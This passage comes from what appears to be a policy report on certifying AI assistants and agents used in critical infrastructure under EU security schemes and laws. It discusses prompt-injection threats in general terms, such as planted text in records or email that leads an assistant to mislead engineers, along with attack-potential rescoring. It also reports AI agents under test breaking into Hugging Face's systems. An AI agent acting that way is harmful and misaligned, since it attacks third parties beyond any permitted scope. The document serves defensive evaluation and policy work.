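| Added tool | A new communication interface that requires a new chip layout: major | Usually major |
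| Model replaced by its supplier | Nearly the same software on a new chip: usually major | Major |

A model with new weights is like the chip with a new layout. The chip's functions and interfaces may be unchanged, but evaluators test it as a new chip because they expect it to leak information differently and react differently to induced faults. Similarly, a retrained model may answer engineers' ordinary questions as well as the old one but respond differently to planted text. The fine-tuning experiments showed that even light retraining can matter. The laboratory could still reuse its results on accounts, tool permissions and the separation of users, since new weights don't affect these.

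Edits to a system prompt are harder to classify because the vendor can't reliably tell which ones are harmless by reading them. A new rule about who approves work orders clearly concerns security, but an edit that looks functional, such as an instruction to use shorter sentences, may affect it too. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, an added restriction on the model's answers made one attack more successful. A certification body should therefore ask for the relevant attacks to be rerun before it accepts a prompt edit as minor.

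Adding a tool can give attackers a new way in even if the tool can only read. If the vendor lets the assistant search incoming email, the assistant gains no new power to act, but anyone who can email the operator can now supply text to the model. The smart-card guide allows some additional applications as minor changes if they follow the card's security guidance and have no side effects. But cards are designed to keep their applications apart, while the assistant's model reads text from all its tools together. Removing a tool or narrowing its permissions would be much easier to justify as a minor change.

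Certification is least suited to an assistant built on a model that an outside supplier updates remotely. If the supplier replaces the weights, the assistant is no longer strictly identical to the certified product, although the vendor has changed nothing. The vendor may not know about the change, and it can't analyse the impact without a description. It would need a contract that fixes the model version, requires notice of any change and lets it check a digital fingerprint of the weights. When the supplier retires that version, the vendor must either have the new one evaluated or stop selling the assistant under the certificate.

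### Patches and customers' own changes

According to Patel, customers must also choose between installing a security patch, which takes them off the certified version, and keeping the certified version with a known vulnerability. Maintenance procedures exist, but they usually take longer than attackers do.

The EUCC partly solves this by letting the vendor include a patch procedure in the original evaluation. The laboratory checks that the procedure works, and the vendor can then use it for three kinds of patch:

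- **Patches outside the target of evaluation.** The vendor reports the patch within five working days, and the certificate stays the same.
- **Minor changes defined in advance.** The vendor sends the patch to the laboratory for review within the same period, and the certification body updates the certificate.
- **Fixes for confirmed vulnerabilities with critical effects.** The vendor may release the patch while the laboratory re-evaluates it.

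An AI vendor could use the last route to release an emergency filter update on the day it confirms a serious prompt injection. New weights that make the model somewhat harder to manipulate have to go through the ordinary review, because they are a major change not prompted by a critical vulnerability.

Customers also depart from the certified configuration on their own, often through a series of reasonable decisions. An administrator might enable an extra data source for one project and forget to disable it. The certificate doesn't change, and usually nobody is responsible for noticing. Patel suggests a status command that reports whether a product is in its evaluated configuration. Cryptographic modules have had a comparable indicator for years. For an AI assistant, the command could compare the weights, system prompt, filter versions and list of tools with those the laboratory tested. It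 would be easy to build, but it can't be the only safeguard, since an intruder with enough control could falsify its output.

### Alternatives to certifying a fixed version

Patel points out that when a company releases software every week, an evaluation that takes months produces a certificate for a version nobody uses any more. He considers certifying either the process that produces the releases or a small core that rarely changes, but thinks neither approach is ready for a scheme to use.

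If a scheme certified the development process, evaluators would examine how the company trains, tests and releases its models, and the laboratory would attack a sample of the releases. This suits models that are updated often. But a careful process can still produce a model with a new weakness, and a customer's version may not be in the sample. The company would probably also rely on automated attacks to check each release. The experiments with 12 published defences showed that such tests lose value as developers adapt to them and attackers change their methods.

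A certificate that covered only a core of the system would stay valid longer. In the network operator's case, the core could consist of the code that blocks every work order without an engineer's approval, plus the accounts and logs. The model, its prompt and its filters would be outside the target of evaluation. Once the laboratory had verified that changes outside the core could not affect its security, the vendor could replace the model as often as it liked and would only have to report each patch. But the certificate would provide no evidence about the model. The assistant might still reveal maintenance records or mislead the engineer who approves the order.

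The EU's AI Act takes a third approach, which is to agree on some changes in advance. A high-risk AI system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The EUCC's patch rules contain a narrower version of this, because the laboratory still reviews each predetermined change.

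This approach works when the effects of a change have clear limits, as with a new entry in a filter's list of blocked file types. With new weights, a provider can specify the training method in advance but not exactly how the new model will respond to an attacker. The parties could agree that the provider may retrain the model if a fixed set of attacks never succeeds against the retrained version in 1,000 trials. This test would catch a return of old weaknesses but might miss new ones.

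The small core is probably the best basis for a certificate that has to last several years, with predetermined changes to cover minor edits. A vendor that wants to make a claim about the model's behaviour still needs to test each new set of weights.

The December 2025 amendment also allows a certification body to certify a "product series", meaning products from one applicant with the same functional basis and purpose but some differences in design, hardware or software. The certification body decides each case, and the Commission's preamble describes similar functions on different platforms or appliances. Two sizes of the same firewall fit that description well. A vendor that wanted to cover future model versions this way would have a weaker case, because nobody can examine how a model that doesn't exist yet differs from the others.

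### An unchanged product and newer attacks

A certified product loses assurance over time even if the vendor never changes it. Most of the vulnerabilities that Janovsky and colleagues matched to certified products became public only after certification. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, the certificate maintenance process considers only changes to the product and gives no assurance against attack methods discovered since the initial certificate.

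A buyer who sees a maintenance report from last month could assume that somebody recently tried to break the product, even though the latest penetration test might be four years old. Under the amended EUCC rules, the summary of each certification report must include the dates of the end of the evaluation, the certificate and, where relevant, the original certificate. The most important date for judging resistance to current attackers is the end of the latest vulnerability analysis.

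Re-assessment is the procedure for an unchanged product facing a changed threat. The same laboratory reuses the results that still apply and concentrates on the vulnerability analysis. It also collects new evidence that the vendor has maintained its development environment. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

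Vendors can request a re-assessment at any time to show that a product resists current attacks, but a vendor that expects a worse result has little reason to request one. The certification body can also start a review "for other justified reasons", and national authorities have to monitor whether certificates still provide the stated assurance as threats evolve. The regulation doesn't require a re-assessment every year or after a particular advance in attack methods, so whether one happens often depends on an official deciding that the threat has changed enough.

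The certification body can suspend a certificate while the vendor works on a remedy. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend it to a total of one year. The vendor must tell its customers about the suspension and publish the reasons, except for sensitive details. Legally, the certificate remains valid throughout, so a buyer who checks only its expiry date could miss the suspension.

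### Re-scoring a flaw for an attacker with AI

Attack potential scores are based on people doing the work. If an AI model does much of it, the ratings for time and expertise can fall even though the product has not changed.

The flaw in the remote-access gateway originally scored 21 points. Suppose AI help reduces one month of work to a day and lets a proficient person replace the expert. Time falls from 4 points to 0 and expertise from 6 to 3, which brings the total to 14 and drops the gateway from AVA_VAN.4 to AVA_VAN.3.

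That calculation leaves the other three factors unchanged, which isn't quite consistent. The original attack needed two weeks of access to a running gateway, but an attack that takes one day can't need more than one day of access. The next table shows how the result depends on what the AI changes.

| Assumption | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Highest level the gateway can pass |
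|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | **21** | AVA_VAN.4 |
| Only time and expertise fall | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | **14** | AVA_VAN.3 |
| Access also falls below one day | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | **11** | AVA_VAN.2 |
| A public AI model also writes the attack program | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | **7** | None |
| Only a tightly restricted AI model can do this | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | **14** | AVA_VAN.3 |
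| The attacker still needs two weeks on the gateway | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | **16** | AVA_VAN.3 |

If the total drops from 16 points to 11, the gateway loses the EU label "high". At 7, it can't pass any AVA_VAN level. But if the attacker has to wait two weeks for an engineer to log in, AI can't shorten the wait and the total stays at 16.

The restricted model receives 7 points because the Common Criteria methodology counts equipment with controlled distribution as bespoke. If an equally capable model became public, those points would disappear, and a 14-point attack could become a 7-point attack without anyone discovering anything new about the gateway. In its July 2026 action plan, the European Commission expects the most advanced abilities to become more accessible over time, including to criminals, because open models are improving.

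Scores based on time and expertise are the most likely to become outdated as AI improves. The attack that took experts from two fields seven months would drop from 27 points to 3 if AI let one proficient person do it in a day. The earlier attack that needed secret weights would fall less, from 26 to 19, because AI help doesn't give the attacker the weights. The product would still drop two levels, from AVA_VAN.5 to AVA_VAN.3. A certification body could use this difference to decide which products to re-assess first.

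Evaluators could also disagree about some of the new scores. They might treat the AI model as equipment, as a reduction in the expertise required, or as both, and laboratories could choose differently. If an AI agent carries out the whole attack, it is unclear whose expertise they should rate. The Common Criteria table also has no row for whether attackers can automate an attack, although CVSS version 4.0 has an optional rating for this.

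### Evidence that AI reduces the effort

The reductions in the gateway example are assumptions. UK AISI's tests provide evidence about the direction and speed of change, but not about that flaw. According to the European Commission's summary, the length of cybersecurity tasks that the most capable models complete unaided in controlled tests has been doubling in months rather than years, and the pace may be increasing.

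*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AISI, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in METR's tests. At that pace, task length would grow about sevenfold in a year (2^(12/4.2) ≈ 7.2). METR's tasks cover software work more generally, so this isn't a direct measure of attacking skill. A Common Criteria evaluation can itself take a year, so an estimate of attacker effort made at the start could be badly out of date before the certificate is issued.

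UK AISI also tests models on a simulated network attack that requires them to link 32 steps. This is closer to a real intrusion than an isolated problem is, but no defenders try to detect or stop the model. The tests therefore don't measure how much AI reduces the points for access, which partly reflect the attacker's risk of being detected.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these test results to a certificate. Specialists set up the experiments, so a model's success doesn't prove that a merely proficient person could achieve the same result. A simulated network may contain flaws that are easier to find than those left in a product after a demanding evaluation. A model may also need many attempts, and a live target could block it after the first few. These results don't justify subtracting 7 points from every existing score.

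In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation found that hundreds of agents had taken part. The breach shows that AI agents can get into a real organisation's systems, which simulations alone couldn't establish. It is weaker evidence about the gateway, because hundreds of agents running on a leading developer's computers are very different from one proficient person with a day to work.

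CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* gives another reason to expect lower scores. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had autonomously found thousands of vulnerabilities. Finding a vulnerability often accounts for much of the time and expertise in a score, though it is only part of an attack.

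Defenders can use the same abilities. CERT-EU has built its own AI-powered penetration testing pipeline, and CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency team, advises vendors to use language models in quality assurance. If a vendor fixes the easiest flaws before certification, the remaining ones may be hard to exploit even with AI. This helps new products more than old ones, and a certified product that its vendor no longer updates is in the worst position. CERT.at warns that code without active maintenance can't keep up, and asks whether humans can react quickly enough to faster attacks.

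### How certification schemes have responded

Certification schemes update their rating rules. ENISA's overview, *EUCC Certification Scheme*, lists new versions of the attack potential guides for smart cards and for hardware devices with security boxes, both adopted in December 2025. The Commission's reasons for such updates include technological developments and the threat landscape. But the amendment that introduced the new versions doesn't mention AI, and neither guide covers AI products or software in general.

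No scheme owner appears to have announced a general re-rating or shorter certificate validity periods in response to AI-assisted attackers. The groups that maintain the guides may be working on such changes, but they don't necessarily publish their early drafts.

New rules would also take time to affect existing certificates. Updated EUCC guides apply to evaluations and re-assessments that begin after the new version takes effect, but evaluations already in progress may continue under the old version. A product certified under the previous guide keeps its AVA_VAN level until someone starts a review.

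The general evaluation methodology has a similar delay. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), published in May, is the fourth edition, but the EUCC's definitions refer to the 2022 edition. Certification bodies may issue certificates under the 2008 edition until the end of 2027. Certificates are normally valid for at most five years, so one issued at the end of 2027 could remain valid until the end of 2032.

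A yearly re-assessment of the vulnerability analysis would address the part of the evaluation that goes out of date fastest. It would also cost less than shortening every certificate to one year, which would be a crude solution because a full evaluation can take longer than that. The laboratory could rescore the residual vulnerabilities in its confidential report for an attacker with the best publicly available AI model, and use the same model to look for new attacks. Certification bodies could start with products whose lowest-scoring known attack is only a few points above the minimum. The gateway, at 21 points against a minimum of 20, would be among the first.

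## What the law and current standards ask of AI in critical infrastructure

The EUCC is voluntary, so a certification body can examine an AI product only if the vendor applies for a certificate. Under Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Act, another EU or national law can make certification compulsory. No EU-wide law appears to do this yet for AI systems in critical infrastructure. In most cases, the vendor may check its own product against the security requirements that apply.

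### Which systems are high-risk under the AI Act

Most of those requirements come from the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and apply to "high-risk" systems. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A footnote in the European Commission's July 2026 action plan uses a looser description, calling AI systems used in critical infrastructure high-risk. Under the Act, a power company's translation software is not high-risk, because it isn't a safety component.

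The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, clarifies what "safety component" means. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

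| AI system at an electricity network operator | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects an overloaded transformer before it catches fire | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent harm |
| Searches maintenance records | Probably not | It assists users |
| Searches records and opens work orders | Unclear | A wrong order might endanger a repair crew |
| Sorts security alerts | Probably not | The AI Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity |

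The Omnibus lets the provider determine the intended purpose, so the vendor of the work-order assistant could describe it as an office tool. An authority could reply that a wrong order might send engineers to a line that is still live. The operator's other safeguards would matter, because if engineers always test a line before touching it, a wrong order wastes a journey but probably endangers nobody.

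It seems odd that a vendor selling the alert assistant solely for cybersecurity may not have to meet the Act's security requirements, since a manipulated alert could let an intruder reach the systems that control the grid. The preamble isn't binding, so an authority could still argue that the requirements apply because the assistant's failure would endanger people.

Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it, register the system and show its reasoning to an authority on request.

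### When the duties begin

Providers of high-risk systems in Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the original date. The European Union postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

Some products will be exempt for much longer. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market at the deadline has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's preamble, one unit lawfully sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A vendor that launches an assistant in November 2027 could therefore still sell it in 2032 without meeting the requirements, provided the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply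 by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

This exemption gives vendors a reason to keep an old model, since replacing it might count as a significant change. The Omnibus does not specify whether new weights alone would count as one. If authorities decided that they did, most assistants would probably lose the exemption within a year or two, because vendors replace their models often.

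### What Article 15(5) requires

A high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates pre-trained components
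- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Article 15(5) appears to cover prompt injection without naming it, because an instruction planted in a maintenance record is an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake. Whether it covers insiders is less clear, since an administrator who misuses a legitimate account is not obviously an unauthorised third party.

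The article also does not specify how strong an attacker the system must resist, whereas an AVA_VAN level commits the vendor to a specific number of attack-potential points. The article only requires the provider's solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". One provider might prepare for an unskilled attacker and another for a foreign intelligence service, and both could claim to comply until an authority or court decided otherwise.

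Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. This suits language models, whose failures are often probabilistic. But the provider chooses both the attacks and the threshold, so it could test only well-known attacks and meet its threshold even if an adaptive attacker would succeed within an hour.

### The provider's internal check

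For critical-infrastructure systems, Article 43(2) prescribes a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity, all without the involvement of an outside body.

The Omnibus did not change this. According to its preamble, biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that currently involve outside assessors. The European Union also added a list of the AI systems that notified bodies (officially designated assessors) can apply to assess. Apart from AI in regulated products, the list covers only biometrics.

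The AI Act's preamble justifies internal control as a starting point because professional certifiers still have little experience with AI outside product safety. This is reasonable, because compulsory assessment by people who can't attack a language model would add cost and false confidence. But developers also judge resistance to attack badly, as the adaptive attacks on 12 published defences showed, so a provider could make the same mistake in good faith and sign its declaration.

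Authorities can later demand the documentation and, under stricter conditions, the source code. For large companies, the maximum fine for breaching the provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers should discourage careless declarations, but they don't help an operator that needs to know before installation whether the product can withstand an attack.

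The Commission could introduce outside assessment without a new law. Article 43(6) allows it to extend the notified-body procedure to infrastructure systems, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Omnibus preserves that power. The Commission may also add categories to the list of systems for notified bodies, which already includes technology codes for generative and agentic AI.

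In an outside assessment under the Act, a notified body would mainly examine the provider's documentation, but it would have to run its own tests if the provider's tests were unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it could also demand access to the trained model and its parameters. An assessor with the right skills could use these powers to attack the system, but the Act doesn't require assessors to imitate an attacker of any particular strength.

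### Certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act

Providers can also use certification to show that a high-risk system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Under Article 42(2), authorities presume that the system meets the requirements covered by its certificate or statement of conformity, if that document was issued under a Cybersecurity Act scheme whose reference has appeared in the Official Journal. The Omnibus added a third paragraph to Article 42 but did not change this rule.

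The security target therefore matters here too, because if the vendor certified only the serving software and user accounts, the certificate would not support any presumption about planted text. Article 42(2) sets no minimum assurance level, so an EUCC certificate at AVA_VAN.2 could qualify just as one at AVA_VAN.5 could, provided it covered the same requirements. If a future AI scheme allowed self-assessment at level "basic", even the vendor's own statement could count.

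Few vendors are likely to use this route soon, because evaluations are expensive and there is no protection profile for AI systems. A provider that is allowed to use internal control has little reason to pay for an evaluation unless its customers require one.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) creates another link. It contains security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU and becomes fully applicable in December 2027. Under Article 12, authorities must treat a high-risk AI product as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if:

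1. the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements;
2. the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet them too; and
3. the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection that Article 15 requires.

The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3) to make it more visible. The last condition matters most for AI, because a manufacturer can't satisfy it with a secure login page and timely patches alone. But the manufacturer writes the declaration, and the assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure, which for an infrastructure system is again internal control.

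The exception concerns products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as "important" or "critical". If such a product would otherwise undergo only internal control under the AI Act, the manufacturer has to follow the Cyber Resilience Act's procedures for the general security requirements. These procedures involve an outside body for critical products and for the higher class of important ones. A smart meter gateway is classed as critical, so one that contained a high-risk AI system would need an outside assessment. The assessor examines the design and carries out suitable tests, but doesn't have to do a full penetration test.

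Under Article 8, the Commission can also require certificates for critical products, at level "substantial" or above. It can add product categories to the list, for example where essential organisations depend critically on them. AI assistants in control rooms might eventually meet that condition. The Commission would first have to study the market effects and member states' readiness, then normally give manufacturers at least six months to adapt.

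The Act covers hosted models only in part. It includes remote processing if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. It excludes cloud services that another company developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. If the network operator's assistant sends every question to a general model run by another company, that model is probably outside the Act. The vendor would still have to exercise due diligence when integrating third-party components, but it might have very little evidence to examine.

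### What model suppliers owe the vendor

Article 25 of the AI Act partly addresses this problem. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The European Union introduced fines for breaching this duty through the Omnibus. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

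If the network operator's assistant counted as high-risk, its vendor would therefore have a stronger position when negotiating access for testers with the model's supplier. The agreement might include notice of model updates and permission to run attacks that the supplier's ordinary terms forbid. Article 25 leaves open whether "technical access" includes the weights, and a supplier would argue that it doesn't.

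A network operator can also become a provider unintentionally if it uses a general assistant as a safety component. It then takes on the provider's duties, including internal control. The original supplier must share documentation and known failure modes and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will probably add this restriction to their terms, so an operator should check for it before changing how it uses a product.

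### The operators' own duties

Operators of critical infrastructure have separate obligations under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. They must manage risks, including those from suppliers, and have procedures for assessing whether their measures work. NIS2 doesn't specifically require them to commission penetration tests.

Article 24 of NIS2 allows member states to require critical infrastructure operators to use certified products. The Commission can impose the same requirement on particular categories of operator if it finds their security insufficient. According to the preamble of the Cyber Resilience Act, member states may set stricter rules for the products such operators use, and any buyer may do so for its own purchases.

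The shortest legal route to compulsory penetration testing of AI products is probably for a government to require operators to buy only assistants certified at level "high", since certification at that level includes the testing. If the requirement took effect before any AI product was certified, however, there would be no assistant that operators could buy. A large operator could start sooner by asking for outside tests in its tenders, and the responses would also show the government how many vendors and laboratories can deliver them.

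DORA contains the clearest legal duty to undergo penetration tests, but it applies to the financial sector. Large banks must let outsiders attack their live systems in threat-led tests. These tests could include a bank's AI assistant if it supported a critical function, although the testers might reach their target without attacking the assistant. The AI Act's entry on critical infrastructure doesn't include banking. It does include electricity supply, but an electricity company can install a high-risk AI system that no outsider has attacked.

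Banking supervisors have also responded to attackers who use AI. On 7 July, Buch (2026), chair of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the largest euro-area banks. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, warns that new models can find vulnerabilities and write working exploits at unprecedented speed. Each bank must submit an action plan by 31 October 2026, with named responsibilities, resources and deadlines.

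The plans should first cover faster patching, better detection and supplier checks, with priority for internet-facing systems. Over the longer term, banks should replace outdated technology and improve recovery. Buch suggests exercises with high-speed attacks and previously unknown flaws, but the letter does not newly require banks to commission penetration tests. It also focuses much more on attacks using AI than on attacks against a bank's own AI. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027, which suggests it takes the deadline seriously.

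The European Commission's action plan announces a secure platform to help operators in other sectors. The platform is due by the end of 2026 and will let organisations try out AI for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. The Commission says participants will use their own tools and bear their own costs, and that the platform is not meant for checking general-purpose models against the AI Act. An operator could use the platform to test how well a model detects intrusions, but would need other tests to find out whether an intruder can manipulate the model.

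### The proposed new Cybersecurity Act

*The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), which the European Commission proposed on 20 January, would replace the 2019 Act, the law behind the EUCC. The Commission acknowledges that implementation of the current certification framework has "stalled". Certification would remain voluntary, so the proposal would not by itself oblige any AI vendor to have a product tested.

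The proposed change that matters most for AI is faster development of certification schemes. *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, reports that ENISA would normally have to develop a new scheme within 12 months. The EUCC took more than four years to get from a draft to rules that applied. A faster procedure would help because AI changes every few months, but somebody would still have to devise a credible way to test the model.

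The proposed certificates for an organisation's "cyber posture" could help an electricity company show that it meets NIS2 requirements, which would reduce paperwork. But they would not establish whether the company's AI assistant resists a skilled attacker.

Parliament and the Council both have to agree before the proposal becomes law. They do not appear to have adopted it by early October 2026, so the 2019 Act still applies.

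### Standards and private certificates

Article 15(5) is so general that much depends on the technical standard explaining how to meet it. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), published in May 2026, is meant to provide that explanation. If the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

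The draft covers all the attacks in Article 15(5) and prompt injection, whether direct or hidden in documents or web pages. Its definition of a configuration usefully includes system prompts and integration settings. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a provider could follow every clause and still have badly protected servers.

A separate clause covers testing, including what triggers a new test, what the attacker knows, red-team exercises and acceptance criteria. The introduction refers to attempts by unauthorised third parties but doesn't grade them by skill or resources. It also lets providers use alternative measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if they justify the choice in their documentation. Some flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but it could let a provider avoid a test that its product would fail.

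The draft reached the public enquiry stage in May 2026, nine months later than planned. CEN-CENELEC expect to publish the final standard in January 2027, less than 11 months before the duties begin. Further delay would leave providers to interpret Article 15(5) largely on their own.

Vendors can already use several other documents. ETSI EN 304 223 is a European baseline security standard for AI models and systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1 is a private certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insuring them.

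| Document | What it covers | Attacker | Penetration testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft EN 18282 | High-risk AI systems | Unauthorised third parties, with no levels of strength | Includes clauses on adversarial and red-team testing |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI models and systems throughout their life | No defined level of strength | Requires security testing; recommends independent testers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | None defined | Not required |
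| AIUC-1 | AI agents and the company that sells them | People trying to manipulate the agent, with no scored level | Requires regular adversarial testing by third parties |

ETSI's standard is a useful minimum. It requires developers to test a system before release and operators to test it before deployment. It also treats a major update as a new version that needs new security tests, which is stricter than some conventional maintenance procedures. But it only recommends independent testers, and "security testing" can mean a brief automated scan or months of skilled work.

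Buyers can easily mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for evidence that a product is secure. The auditor checks whether the company has policies, assigns responsibilities and follows up on risks. A company can do all this well and still sell an assistant that obeys instructions planted by an attacker. The certificate can still be worth having, because a company with poor records will struggle to reproduce a fault or trace an altered model.

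AIUC-1 comes closest to certification based on attacks. Outside testers try to manipulate the agent, and technical testing is repeated every quarter, so the results should stay much more current than those of a five-year certificate. An insurer also has a financial reason to want tests that predict real losses. However, AIUC-1 has no equivalent of the EU's authorisation of laboratories by public authorities. It also doesn't score the effort an attack needs, so buyers can't tell from the certificate alone whether the agent would resist an expert who worked on it for a month.

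ENISA has instead studied how existing certification schemes could apply to AI. In its 2023 report on AI and standardisation, the agency found that general standards for information security and quality management could address many of the risks, given suitable guidance, but that gaps remained for AI's particular features. Extending the EUCC to AI would keep its scored level of attacker capability and its publicly supervised laboratories, both of which the other documents lack. Evaluations would still be slow, however, and scheme owners would have to decide how to score an attack that works only some of the time.

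### The United States and the United Kingdom

American guidance builds on security controls that organisations already use. In August 2025, NIST announced plans for "overlays" that adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to AI. They would cover generative and predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. An agency that runs a chatbot could then add AI-specific measures to its existing security plan.

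SP 800-53 includes a control for penetration testing and another for independent testers, and NIST puts both in its baseline for high-impact federal systems. A high-impact federal AI system would therefore normally need a penetration test by independent testers, which is more than the AI Act requires. But SP 800-53 doesn't generally bind private infrastructure companies. The mandatory standards for the North American power grid require regular vulnerability assessments, some of which can be done on paper.

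CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance in December 2025 on using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. It wrote this with Australian authorities and other partners, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, test it thoroughly and keep humans responsible for safety. They warn that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems.

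Following this advice makes safety depend less on the model's resistance to attack. If the network operator's assistant can only suggest a work order, and separate equipment prevents anyone from energising a line under repair, a successful prompt injection does far less damage. But the guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't specify what kind of attacker a system must withstand or set a pass mark that a buyer could put in a contract.

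The UK has also relied mainly on voluntary guidance for AI security. ETSI based its standard on the government's 2025 code of practice, so a vendor can largely prepare for both at once. Operators of essential services have binding duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require "appropriate and proportionate" security measures but do not prescribe a penetration test for each AI product. A regulator could still ask an operator why it trusted an untested AI assistant, especially one that could change how the grid runs.

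## What a requirement equal to level "high" would contain for an AI system

No certification scheme has a requirement at level "high" written for AI systems. A government or a large buyer could assemble most of one from existing rules. The example below does this for a hypothetical product, using proposed thresholds, to show which rules are missing.

Suppose a vendor sells an AI agent for the control room of an electricity transmission company. The agent reads alarms and weather data and drafts switching plans, which list the switches that operators must open and close, for instance to isolate a line for repair. After an operator approves a plan, the agent can send some of the plan's commands to the control system.

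Research prototypes come close to this. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes language models connected to a digital twin (a computer model that runs on operating measurements) of the Greek transmission network. The language models can only choose tools from a fixed list, and separate code blocks any action with side effects until an operator approves it.

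### A short security target

The assets are the ability to send switching commands, the plans and alarm summaries that operators rely on, confidential network data, the weights and the system prompt. The vendor claims that the product maintains four objectives under attack:

| Objective | What the product must ensure |
|---|---|
| Approval | The agent sends a command only if an authorised operator has approved that exact command |
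| Permitted commands | The agent sends only the types of command on a fixed list, which excludes changes to protection relays (the devices that disconnect faulty equipment) |
| Sound advice | Planted text does not make the agent hide a priority alarm or propose a plan that exceeds the network's limits |
| Confidentiality | The agent does not disclose network data to anyone without permission |

Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider an objective such as "the system should be safe" too vague to test. An evaluator can check in a log whether a command was approved. It is harder to judge whether advice is sound, so the security target would also have to list the priority alarms and the network limits.

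Most of the attackers in the requirement come from *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room: an outsider who sends notices or requests, a person posing as staff, a compromised supplier, and a compromised auxiliary AI agent. The requirement adds an employee who misuses an ordinary account. It leaves out two operators who collude and an intruder who already controls the control system, because they can do damage without the AI agent.

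The vendor assumes that guards protect the control room, that operators have time to read each plan, and that the protection relays work without the agent. Its most doubtful assumption is that measurements from the network are correct. It does not assume that the weather data are correct, because an outside company supplies them.

### The assembled requirement

| Item | Requirement | Existing rule |
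|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The certificate covers the weights, system prompt, filters, tooling, approval code and serving software, each identified by version or digital fingerprint | EUCC Article 10(2) requires a clear statement of what is certified; no rule says that the model must be included |
| Attacker strength | The product withstands every attack that scores below 20 points (AVA_VAN.4) | Common Criteria scale; an AI product would need the exception in EUCC Article 7(3) and (4) |
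| Testers' access | Testers have the weights, system prompt and tooling code while they search, then repeat each attack with only the attacker's access | EUCC Article 8 on information and source code; ENISA's smart-card rules on open samples; no rule mentions weights |
| Testers' qualifications | An authorised laboratory has found planted weaknesses in a language-model agent and shown that it can contain one | EUCC authorisation; DORA's rules on scope and kill switches; no rule requires the trial with an agent |
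| Infrastructure tests | Testers attack the serving software, accounts, model registry and update route, including the vendor's own systems | Common Criteria vulnerability analysis for the product; RAND's SL3, which is only advice, for the vendor's systems |
| Behaviour tests | Testers use adaptive attacks through every source that an attacker could write to, in a simulated grid | Draft EN 18282 covers red-team tests; no rule sets the attacker's strength for them |
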